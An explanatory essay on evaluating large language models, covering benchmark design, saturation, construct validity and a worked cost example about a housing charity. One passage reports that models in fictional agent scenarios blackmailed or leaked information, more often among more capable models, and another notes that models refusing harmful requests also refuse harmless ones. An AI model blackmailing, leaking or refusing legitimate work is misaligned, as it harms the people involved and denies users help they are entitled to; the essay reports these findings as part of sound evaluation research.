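# Useful evaluation of large language models: reasoning, specialist knowledge and societal impact

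## What a language model evaluation is, and the three dimensions it covers

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and tune those numbers until the network predicts well across a vast collection of text. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the statistical modelling of language back to Claude Shannon in the 1950s. The modern kind of model dates from 2017, when researchers introduced a network design called the Transformer. Developers then found that using more parameters and more text kept improving the results.

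A language model learns skills such as summarising a lease or adding up a bill in training, without being explicitly programmed for them, so even its developers find out what it can do largely by trying it. An evaluation is any systematic test of what a model does, from a fixed set of questions to a trial with users. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

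### How an ability becomes a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and uses GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, to show the parts of any benchmark. The first is the construct, the ability or property that the makers want to measure, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so the makers choose a task to stand in for it (answering short word problems) and collect a set of items, the individual problems. A metric turns each answer into points, which add up to a score. People then use the score to support a claim about the construct.

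*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, an OpenAI dataset of about 8,500 math problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and OpenAI kept 1,319 of them for testing. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person eats. Beth bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person eats 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

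Exact match, the usual metric for GSM8K, scores only the final answer and not the working. A program extracts the final answer from the model's output, compares it with the reference answer, and awards one point for a match and none otherwise. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes one method, which takes the last number in the output and strips out commas, dollar signs and one trailing full stop before comparing. When the reference answer is 6, a reply that ends "so each person eats 6" earns the point, but one that ends "6 each, which uses up all 96" does not, because the last number is 96. A model that reaches 6 by flawed reasoning also earns the point, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions do reach the right answer this way.

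A score of 90% means that nine in ten final numbers matched the reference answers. Whether it also shows that the model can reason depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct, in this case reasoning. Exact match is still popular because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else.

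Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Abstention means that a model declines to answer or says it does not know. Under exact match, an abstention scores zero, the same as a confident mistake. Saturation means that leading models score too close to the top of a benchmark to be told apart.

GSM8K illustrates saturation. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results with ordinary fine-tuning and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on rewriting test items, reports that GPT-5 answered 96.66% of the test items correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.12%, a difference of six problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) estimates that about 5% of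 GSM8K problems contain errors, which would be around 66 of the test items, so these scores are not a sound basis for choosing between the two models.

Many benchmarks besides GSM8K are saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark was valid, the models have learned to do the task.

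### The two stages and three dimensions

Several surveys have tried to organise the large literature on language model benchmarks. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, National Taiwan University, June 2024) organises its review around whether a model is a useful tool. It divides evaluation into two stages. The first, "core ability", covers what a model needs to produce good text, and the second, "agent", covers what it can do when it plans, uses software tools or controls a robot.

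Core ability has three dimensions, and reasoning has the most subdivisions. Logical reasoning covers drawing conclusions from premises, generalising from cases and guessing at explanations. A typical item states that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, then asks what Gertrude fears. GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning. Commonsense reasoning relies on everyday knowledge, such as knowing that a shopper puts grapes in the grocery cart just before checking out. Multi-hop reasoning means chaining facts. For example, to say whether the director of *Interstellar* was born in Paris, a model must first identify the director. Structured data reasoning means finding the answer in a table, a database or a graph of linked facts.

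The second dimension, societal impact, covers safety and truthfulness. Peng and colleagues divide safety into harmful content, security (including leaks of personal data) and ethics, and they divide truthfulness into hallucination, which is the fabrication of facts, and bias. One of their examples is MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver approaches a pedestrian crossing the street, and the model chooses between slowing down and running the pedestrian over.

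The third dimension, domain knowledge, covers finance, law, psychology, medicine and education. In the medical example, ChatGPT listed the correct illness first for 75.6% of 45 short case descriptions, compared with 72.1% for physicians on the same cases.

The agent stage covers planning and seven kinds of application, including web browsing, code and robots that pick things up. WebShop, for instance, is a simulated online shop where the model has to find the right product by following written shopping instructions. It has 12,087 instructions, 500 of them for testing. When Peng and colleagues wrote, people still did better than models on every measure.

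They finish with five directions for future work:

- Dynamic evaluation, in which items change automatically, because facts go out of date and old items leak into training data.
- Language models as graders of other models' answers, once researchers have dealt with known faults such as a preference for text from the same model.
- Root cause analysis, to find out why a model gave an answer and whether it had the ability or had memorised a similar question.
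- Finer-grained evaluation of agents, with grading of each step and more realistic surroundings.
- Large benchmarks for robots, comparable to what the ImageNet picture collection did for computer vision.

The proposals for dynamic evaluation and root cause analysis both respond to the worry that a score cannot be used to tell ability from memory, which still seems justified. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing test items. They found that keeping benchmarks private made no measurable difference to saturation on its own, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Peng and colleagues discuss the gap between simulation and real use for robots, but for everything else they propose no check on whether a score predicts how a model performs once people rely on it.

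### How far the survey gets

Peng and colleagues open with a good idea, that evaluation should determine "the tasks and responsibility" models should take on, which ties scores to a decision. Most of the survey then lists datasets, giving each one's size, coverage and perhaps its best-performing model. They speak of "confirming" core ability before moving on to agents, but they never say what score would confirm it or how to tell a useful evaluation from a useless one.

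The catalogue also needs checking before anyone borrows from it. By the survey's own definitions, its table of logical reasoning swaps the inductive and deductive examples. The Gertrude item, for instance, applies a general rule to a single sheep but is labelled as induction. The list of bias benchmarks includes an unrelated 2008 paper on measuring the performance of investment managers. The survey's categories are still useful, but its performance figures are out of date because they come mainly from GPT-3, ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4, which have all been far surpassed.

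The name "societal impact" overstates what that dimension covers. Nearly everything in it is a model-level test, meaning a test of the model's own outputs. For example, testing whether a model picks the kind option in a dilemma about a pedestrian doesn't measure any effect on society. One study did measure an effect on people, by recording participants' attitudes to vaccination messages that GPT-3 wrote, but it oddly appears under psychology.

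### Whether core ability has to come first

Other surveys don't use the two stages. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into capability, alignment and safety, and counts tool use as a capability alongside reasoning. Ni and colleagues sort 283 benchmarks into general, domain-specific and target-specific groups, and treat agents as one of several targets.

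The case for a sequence is that agent work draws on the simpler abilities. A model that cannot follow a refund policy on paper is unlikely to apply one in a live conversation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared models released in 2024 and 2025 on their combined scores from two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, and their success on 40 simulated retail tasks that take several turns to complete. Across 20 models the rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order on both and 0 no relation. The association is real but loose, and with so few models, an evaluator who picked an agent by its knowledge score would often pick wrongly.

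Wang and colleagues also tested the models' conduct in scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). The scenarios were fictional and the sample was small, but the results are enough to rule out the assumption that an able model will also be a well-behaved agent.

Even when one ability depends on another, evaluators can test them in either order. Someone who wants an agent to handle refunds can test candidates on refunds first, then use reasoning or knowledge tests to find out why some failed. Core tests cost little, so they are a reasonable first filter when there are many candidates, but they cannot replace a trial on the actual task.

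### Whether the three dimensions come apart

When a tenant asks a model whether the landlord may keep the deposit, a good answer needs the right statute (domain knowledge), a correct application of it to the tenant's facts (reasoning) and no invented court cases (truthfulness). If the answer depends on where the tenant lives and the question leaves that out, the model should say so. A wrong answer could be a failure in any of these dimensions, and the score alone doesn't show which. The survey's own entries are also hard to sort by dimension. Its section on law includes a test of statutory reasoning, on which GPT-3 reached 78%, and a finding that models put hallucinated information into summaries of court judgments.

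Factor analysis offers a statistical approach to the question. Researchers look at which scores rise and fall together across many models and work out how few underlying quantities would reproduce the pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to ten prominent capability benchmarks and 156 models, and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Earlier results differ somewhat. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three separable factors in 2023 with a sample of 29 models, though their "comprehension" and "reasoning" factors still correlated at 0.51.

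Safety benchmarks show a different pattern. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three factors to explain 77% of the variation: refusal strictness, truthfulness and sensitivity to harm in context. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

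On this evidence, the survey divides its dimensions oddly. It splits capability scores across two dimensions although they largely rise and fall together, and it puts safety and truthfulness in one although their scores do not. This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. Bigger and better-funded models improve at most things at once, so their scores correlate even if the abilities are unrelated, much as height and vocabulary rise together across schoolchildren. The truthfulness factor also rests on just two benchmarks, one of which was designed to test refusals.

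A lack of ability can even look like safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, gives a model points for each part of a harmful task it completes, and they treated a low total as a sign of safety. By that measure, the safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest science scores in the group. It may have refused the tasks, but a model that attempted them and failed would also have looked safe.

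The three dimensions are therefore best treated as a checklist of ways an answer can go wrong. An evaluator cannot measure each one independently, and adding them up into one score would hide what the tenant's adviser needs to know.

### What makes an evaluation useful

An evaluation is useful when its result can correctly change a decision, such as whether to deploy, buy or restrict a model, or whether to trust a claim about it.

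An example with invented figures illustrates both halves of that definition. A housing charity is deciding whether to let a model draft replies to tenants. It will save £10,000 if the drafts are sound and lose £20,000 putting things right if they are not. Before any testing, the charity thinks the drafts have a 60% chance of being sound. Using the model would then lose £2,000 on average (0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 20,000), so the charity would decline. With a perfect test, it would use the model only if the drafts were sound, gaining £6,000 on average, which is the most any test could be worth to it. The test would be worth nothing if the trustees were going to make the same decision whatever the result.

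*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives this last point formally for a firm that runs an AI agent. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs in response to the evaluation's results, the evaluation leaves its losses unchanged, and the firm is worse off by the cost of the programme.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which is why the definition includes the word "correctly". Suppose the charity's test passes 90% of sound models and half of unsound ones. The charity still gains £1,400 on average by acting on the result. If the test passes 70% of unsound models, the charity loses £200 on average and would do better to ignore it. Zhang and Esposito describe a misleading result at a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw scores levelled off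 even though the agent was improving. A manager who relied on the raw trend could have scrapped changes that worked.

How useful a benchmark is depends on who is using it and what they are deciding. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. Academic researchers often accepted a higher score as progress in itself. People who worked on products and policy used public benchmarks mainly to rule models out. A good score was not enough for them to deploy a model, and they went on to run their own tests. The sample is small and entirely American, but their caution about good scores makes sense, because a good score on someone else's task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on one's own.

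The work therefore starts with the decision. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the same order. Evaluators define their objectives and choose benchmarks, then run the tests, then analyse and report the results. NIST adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

In a fuller evaluation, the evaluator first defines the decision to be made and what a score would have to show to affect it. The next step is to read the published scores, which are free and may rule out some models. The evaluator then tests reasoning and specialist knowledge, and afterwards runs trials with the people who will use the model, because a correct answer does not help someone who misreads it. Next, the evaluator tests truthfulness, bias and safety, and then studies the effects on people and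 society, which tests of outputs alone cannot reveal. Analysis and reporting come last, but a careful evaluator sets the rules for both before seeing any results.

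## Deciding what the evaluation is for and what its score must show

The invented housing charity is the running example, with more detail and new figures. It advises tenants by email and receives more messages than its advisers can answer. The trustees are deciding whether to let one particular language model draft replies for the next year, with an adviser reading each draft before it goes out. If they decide against it, the charity carries on as it is.

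*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling who will use a result, and for which decision, before anyone designs a test. The paper is about dangerous skills in cybersecurity, but its questions also apply to other evaluations. They include whether the result will decide the matter alone, and whether experts will interpret it or a program will turn it straight into a verdict. At the charity, the head of advice will interpret the result and the trustees will treat it as their main evidence.

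The charity also has to define what it means by a good model. One trustee wants accuracy, an adviser wants a kind tone, and the tenants mostly want to keep their homes. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the term "context specification" for turning scattered concerns like these into explicit definitions that can be observed and measured. The charity decides to measure misleading replies, which it defines as those that would cause a tenant to miss a deadline or give up a legal right. It will count the model as good if no more than one reply in 100 is misleading after the adviser's usual check. Tone matters too, but the charity leaves it out of the test because advisers can fix it in seconds and it wouldn't change the trustees' decision.

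### What a test is worth

Suppose that using a good model would gain the charity £10,000 and using a bad one would lose it £30,000. From what they have read, the trustees put the chance that the model is good at 0.7. The expected value of using it untested is then 0.7 × £10,000 − 0.3 × £30,000 = −£2,000, so they would decline, and neither gain nor lose anything. They would need to be more than 75% sure that the model is good to use it untested, since at 75% the expected gains and losses cancel out.

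Now suppose a test passes 90% of good models and 20% of bad ones. If the trustees use the model only when it passes, they gain 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 on average from the good models and lose 0.3 × 0.2 × 300 = 18 from the bad ones. The test is worth 45, or £4,500, so the charity shouldn't pay more than that for it. A pass raises the chance that the model is good from 70% to 91%.

A test that passes 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones has no value. After a pass, the chance that the model is good is still 70%, and trustees who acted on the result would lose 18 on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from making the best possible use of a signal. This value is never negative because the user can always ignore the signal, though trustees who have just paid for a test may find it hard to ignore the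 result.

| Test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Value to the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 45 |
| Careful, with a stricter pass mark | 70% | 5% | 44.5 |
| Rough | 90% | 50% | 18 |
| Uninformative | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The stricter pass mark rejects three times as many good models, yet the test is worth almost as much, because a bad model harms the charity three times as much as a good one helps it. The test's value also depends on how sure the trustees already are that the model is good. If they are less than 40% sure, even a pass on the careful test would not persuade them to use it, and if they are more than 96% sure, a fail would not put them off. In either case the test would not change their decision, so they could skip it and save the money.

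Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design a test, because disagreement does more damage once results are in. They add that a good threshold is reasonably easy to measure and has a justified connection to the harm in question. The charity plans to have the model draft replies to 200 past enquiries, and will pass it if at most ten drafts (5%) are misleading. It assumes that advisers will catch four in five misleading drafts, which would leave at most one misleading reply in 100.

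A result also goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast the reliability of their job-interviewing agent changed for reasons the firm's records did not explain. After about five weeks, the uncertainty had grown as large as the biggest difference they saw around any logged update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from a few sudden shifts at one company, so five weeks is not a general rule. But the cause is common enough, since a vendor can change a model without changing its name.

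They also derive how often to repeat a test. When sampling error is small compared with drift, the best interval between tests is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of one round of testing, κ reflects how much unreliability costs, and q is the rate of drift. The firm should therefore test half as often if a round costs four times as much, and twice as often if drift is four times as fast.

### From a score to a decision

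Nobody can look up the 90% and the 20% for a new test, so the charity has to argue that a pass means what it hopes. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) offers a way to set out such an argument. Michael Kane, who works on educational testing, treats validity as a property of a proposed interpretation or use of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The argument consists of a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

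Suppose the adviser marks eight of the 200 drafts as misleading, so the model passes. The first inference, scoring, goes from the drafts to the marks, and it fails if the adviser misses errors in fluent prose. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessing trainees, lists the selection and training of raters among the evidence for this step.

A scoring rule can also misjudge answers when no human does the marking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives an example from ImageNet, an image recognition test that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks. Two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earn no marks, although all five guesses could sensibly describe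 a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

The second inference, generalisation, goes from these 200 enquiries to others of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are sufficient to support it: the items are independent of the model, they are a random sample, and there are enough of them. Enquiries from a public web forum might not be independent of the model, because it may have trained on them. Enquiries that an adviser picked out as interesting would not be a random sample.

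Extrapolation means inferring from test results how a model will perform in real use. The charity's past enquiries may be tidier than new ones, which people send from their phones and which leave out details such as the date on an eviction notice. Researchers who rebuilt ImageNet by the original method found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although the ranking of the models held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how often any model will err. A ranking would not be enough for the charity, which needs to know how often its model will err.

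Evidence from outside the test helps to check whether a rising score reflects a real improvement. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues while their reliability scores were rising. Users may have become less inclined to complain, so the tickets suggest that reliability improved but don't show by how much.

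The last inference is the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a decision rule reflect what the outcomes are worth, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful wider effects. Eight misleading drafts in 200 may be tolerable if they are spread evenly across tenants, but the trustees might reasonably refuse if all eight went to tenants who write in a second language.

Interpreting a low score also requires an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached only 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that before concluding that lives are unpredictable, researchers have to rule out a sample that was too small or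 a survey that missed what mattered. If the charity's model had failed, the trustees would likewise want to know whether it would have passed with better instructions.

#### An audit of a real scale

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies Kane's steps, with checks registered in advance, to the scale of AI capability it uses to build a price index for AI services. Scoring failed because six of the nine testable reference points behaved differently for models from different release years. The paper could not establish generalisation. Extrapolation passed, partly because capability on the scale rose with release date (a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models). The decision step also passed, although the estimates had smaller errors for the most capable models, the opposite of the expected pattern.

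It is refreshing to see authors publish a failure in the foundations of their own work. The pass for extrapolation is less impressive than it looks, because newer models are better at most things and nearly any measure of capability, even a poor one, would rise with release date. The scale also tracked two external criteria, which is stronger evidence. Neither result makes up for the weakness in scoring, since Kane argues that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot offset a weakness in another.

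#### Sound studies that do not join up

Each step in an argument from a benchmark score to a decision may have support, yet the steps may not connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a typical chain in legal work: a base model scores well on a benchmark, a company builds a research tool from it, lawyers review the output, and a firm sets a policy based on the expected savings. The benchmark covers only the first stage. A separate study of reviewed memos might be sound but still provide no link to the benchmark, because it tested a different system on different cases. Reynolds recommends that evaluators compare the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of each study before joining them. Vendors had advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more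 than 17% of queries.

The charity has a gap of this kind. Its test measures drafts before the adviser checks them, while its definition of a good model applies to replies after the check. Only the assumption that advisers catch four in five misleading drafts connects the two. If that is right, a 4% error rate in the drafts becomes 0.8% in the replies, and the model is good. If busy advisers catch only half, the rate becomes 2%, and the trustees have approved a bad model even though the test was accurate. They could measure the catch rate, or avoid relying on the assumption by testing the checked replies directly. Reynolds notes that a local study can replace a benchmark in this way.

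### What it would take to measure reasoning

The charity's argument concerns misleading replies, which a competent adviser can recognise. A developer's claim that a model reasons well is harder to check, because the model's answers are only evidence of reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to support such claims. They wrote that construct validity matters whenever nobody accepts any one criterion or set of test content as an adequate definition of the quality being measured.

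One of their examples is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test's author only wants to predict sweaty palms, that correlation is enough evidence. If the author says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense their friends think the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety interpretation. They hardly correlate with the students' career aims, which counts against ambition.

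Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and researchers test an interpretation by checking whether the expected relations appear. When one doesn't, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the study. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test until the cause is known.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later extended construct validity to every interpretation and use of a score. In 1975 he gave the example of a spelling test that a teacher reads aloud. A low score shows that the pupil failed to spell the words, but the teacher must rule out deafness, inattention and lack of interest before concluding that the pupil cannot spell. The same caution applies to language models, which can fail a reasoning test by putting the answer in the wrong format.

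Messick also held that anyone defending the use of a test must weigh its social consequences, and Kane's steps are a more practical development of this view. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the view merges two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it. He has a point, since eight misleading drafts in 200 mean the same thing whatever the trustees do next. But the trustees need to know both what the score means and whether to act on it, and keeping the decision as a separate step in the argument allows for Cizek's distinction.

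Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. This definition doesn't require a network of correlations or a review of consequences. A thermometer meets it because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury.

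#### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Freiesleben objects to Borsboom's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning inside it, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study models' internal workings have traced narrow behaviours, such as how a model adds numbers, but nothing as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also thinks it would be too strict to stop talking about models' capabilities altogether, as a defender of Borsboom could propose, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

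The complaint against Messick and Kane is that they explain how to defend an inference from a score but offer little help in defining reasoning. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben adds that networks are easier to build for models than for people, because a researcher can put the same model, but not the same person, through hundreds of tests.

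Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw up the network before writing any test. The suggested starting point is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities that connects reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to neighbouring abilities, such as working memory.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. Check that the items represent the task, that independent benchmarks of the same task agree, and that scores predict any real-world outcome people want to use them for.
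3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it across many models with scores for other abilities. It should correlate with working memory, and it should not correlate with abilities that the theory treats as separate.
4. Where the data and the theory conflict, revise one of them. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

This is a theory of human minds, and it may not fit models. Some studies suggest that models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory, which the theory does not predict. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may turn out to be different, but wants to start from the human one because people understand "reasoning" in its human sense and draw conclusions accordingly.

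That is a fair reason for the starting point, but the third step may be less demanding than it sounds. Models that score well on one capability tend to score well on others, so a positive correlation between reasoning and memory scores is weak evidence. The predictions worth testing are those of no correlation, such as Freiesleben's illustrative prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence.

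The disagreement matters most to people who want to use the word "reasoning". Freiesleben concedes that the inferential approach will have more to contribute once researchers understand the constructs better and attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. The charity is already asking a practical question and can answer it without a theory of reasoning. Reynolds, replying to Freiesleben, similarly argues that evaluators can check whether benchmark evidence applies to a particular use without settling which capability the model has.

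### How benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well published benchmarks support the claims people make with them. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

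Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore reliable enough to show broad patterns, but differences of two or three points mean little.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". Some of the same researchers later wrote, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, that about half of papers gave no clear definition. That is a looser claim than the review's finding that about a fifth gave no definition at all.

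Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, made up at least part of 40.7%. In 12.3%, all the items came from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance.

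Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. That figure may be too high, because the reviewers counted authors who merely suggested that their design was closer to what users want. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is stronger evidence and the kind the charity would look for.

#### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

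The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and applies them to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as a trial.

1. Define what you are measuring. GSM8K does well here, since its makers describe both the problems and the informal reasoning that they hope to probe. They also say that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension and partly from logic. Bean and colleagues would rate how much of each every problem demands.
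2. Measure that and nothing else. A model can reason correctly and then slip on the arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues would let a model answer with an expression, such as 96 ÷ 16, and have the scoring program work it out.
3. Choose representative items. The writers worked from varied prompts, and other people checked the problems. Reworded versions of each question would show whether a model depends on the phrasing.
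4. Admit the limits of reused data. The makers wrote GSM8K from scratch, so this does not arise.
5. Prepare for contamination. GSM8K needed a secret reserve of problems and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers to find and remove the file from training data. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that contamination has occurred.
6. Use statistics to compare models. The makers had a large sample and reported the spread of results over several runs.
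7. Analyse the errors. They did not, although other researchers later sorted GSM8K mistakes into types and used them to guide improvements.
8. Justify the claim to validity. The makers explained how their problems improved on earlier sets in quality and scale, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, and that anyone who takes the score as evidence of "logical reasoning" needs to justify that. That seems right, but the checklist passes GSM8K on human checking even though some of its problems still contain errors. A benchmark's makers can follow a recommended procedure and still get a poor result, so a buyer should look at a sample of the items and answers as well as the completed checklist.

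The checklist also doesn't require anyone to compare scores with how models later perform in use, though that comparison would be the most useful evidence for the trustees. It does call for a justification of the benchmark's relevance to real applications, but the benchmark's makers can supply that in a paragraph.

The review has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, where many medical and legal tests appear. The automatic screening may have wrongly excluded some papers. The sample stops in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the tests of long agent tasks that have appeared since.

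### Whether validation costs too much

A natural objection is that this work takes longer than a benchmark stays useful, and that the models in a study will be obsolete by the time someone has built a network for reasoning and tested every part of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that their method "imposes substantial demands on researchers". Bean and colleagues note that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly, and a result on a deployed system may be out of date within weeks.

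Nobody seriously proposes fully validating every test, though the objection would be reasonable if they did. Bean and colleagues expect authors to skip some recommendations and ask them to explain why. Several of the recommendations also take little work. Writing down a definition and reporting the uncertainty in a score takes an afternoon, so the effort involved can't explain why 84% of benchmarks included no statistical comparison.

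The value of information sets a budget for the more expensive work. Suppose the charity starts with the rough test in the table, which uses questions from a public forum and a single marker, and is worth 18. Switching to the charity's own unpublished enquiries and adding a second marker turns it into the careful test, worth 45, so the improvement is worth up to 27, or £2,700. After that, even a perfect test would add only 25. A programme of research into the nature of legal reasoning would cost far more than it could be worth to the trustees, though it might be worth the money to a developer whose benchmark thousands of buyers will consult.

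Freiesleben and Zezulka advise concentrating effort on the weakest part of the argument. At the charity, the weakest part is probably the guess that advisers catch four in five misleading drafts. To test this, the head of advice could add 50 drafts with known errors to the advisers' normal work, with their general consent, and count how many they correct before anything goes out.

A test is worth less if its result expires sooner. If the vendor replaced the model after three months, the gains and losses would shrink to about a quarter of the yearly figures, and the value of the careful test would fall from 45 to about 11. But the charity could reuse the enquiries, the marking guide and the measured catch rate for the next model, provided that the enquiries stayed private and the advisers' work did not change much. It would then pay only for new drafts and the time to mark them.

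## Reading leaderboards and published scores

The housing charity's trustees estimated a 70% chance that their model is good, based on what they had read. Most buyers start their reading with a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Published scores are free and can change an estimate before anyone pays for a test. Some leaderboards average a model's results on several benchmarks. Others use ratings calculated from the votes of members of the public, who choose between two answers.

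### Averaged scores

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers, publishes a widely used average of benchmark scores called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how version 5.0.1 combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmarks and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, tasks across business apps (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
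| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode (15%); Terminal-Bench (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt, research problems in physics (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual recall (10%) and avoiding invented answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, hard expert questions (10%) |

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, lists the category scores for Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is the model's total score, 26.0. A rival that scored 27 in every category would rank higher on the index. But a buyer who mostly wants office work might give knowledge work half the weight and each of the other categories a sixth. Mistral Large 4 would then score 30.9, while the rival would still score 27.

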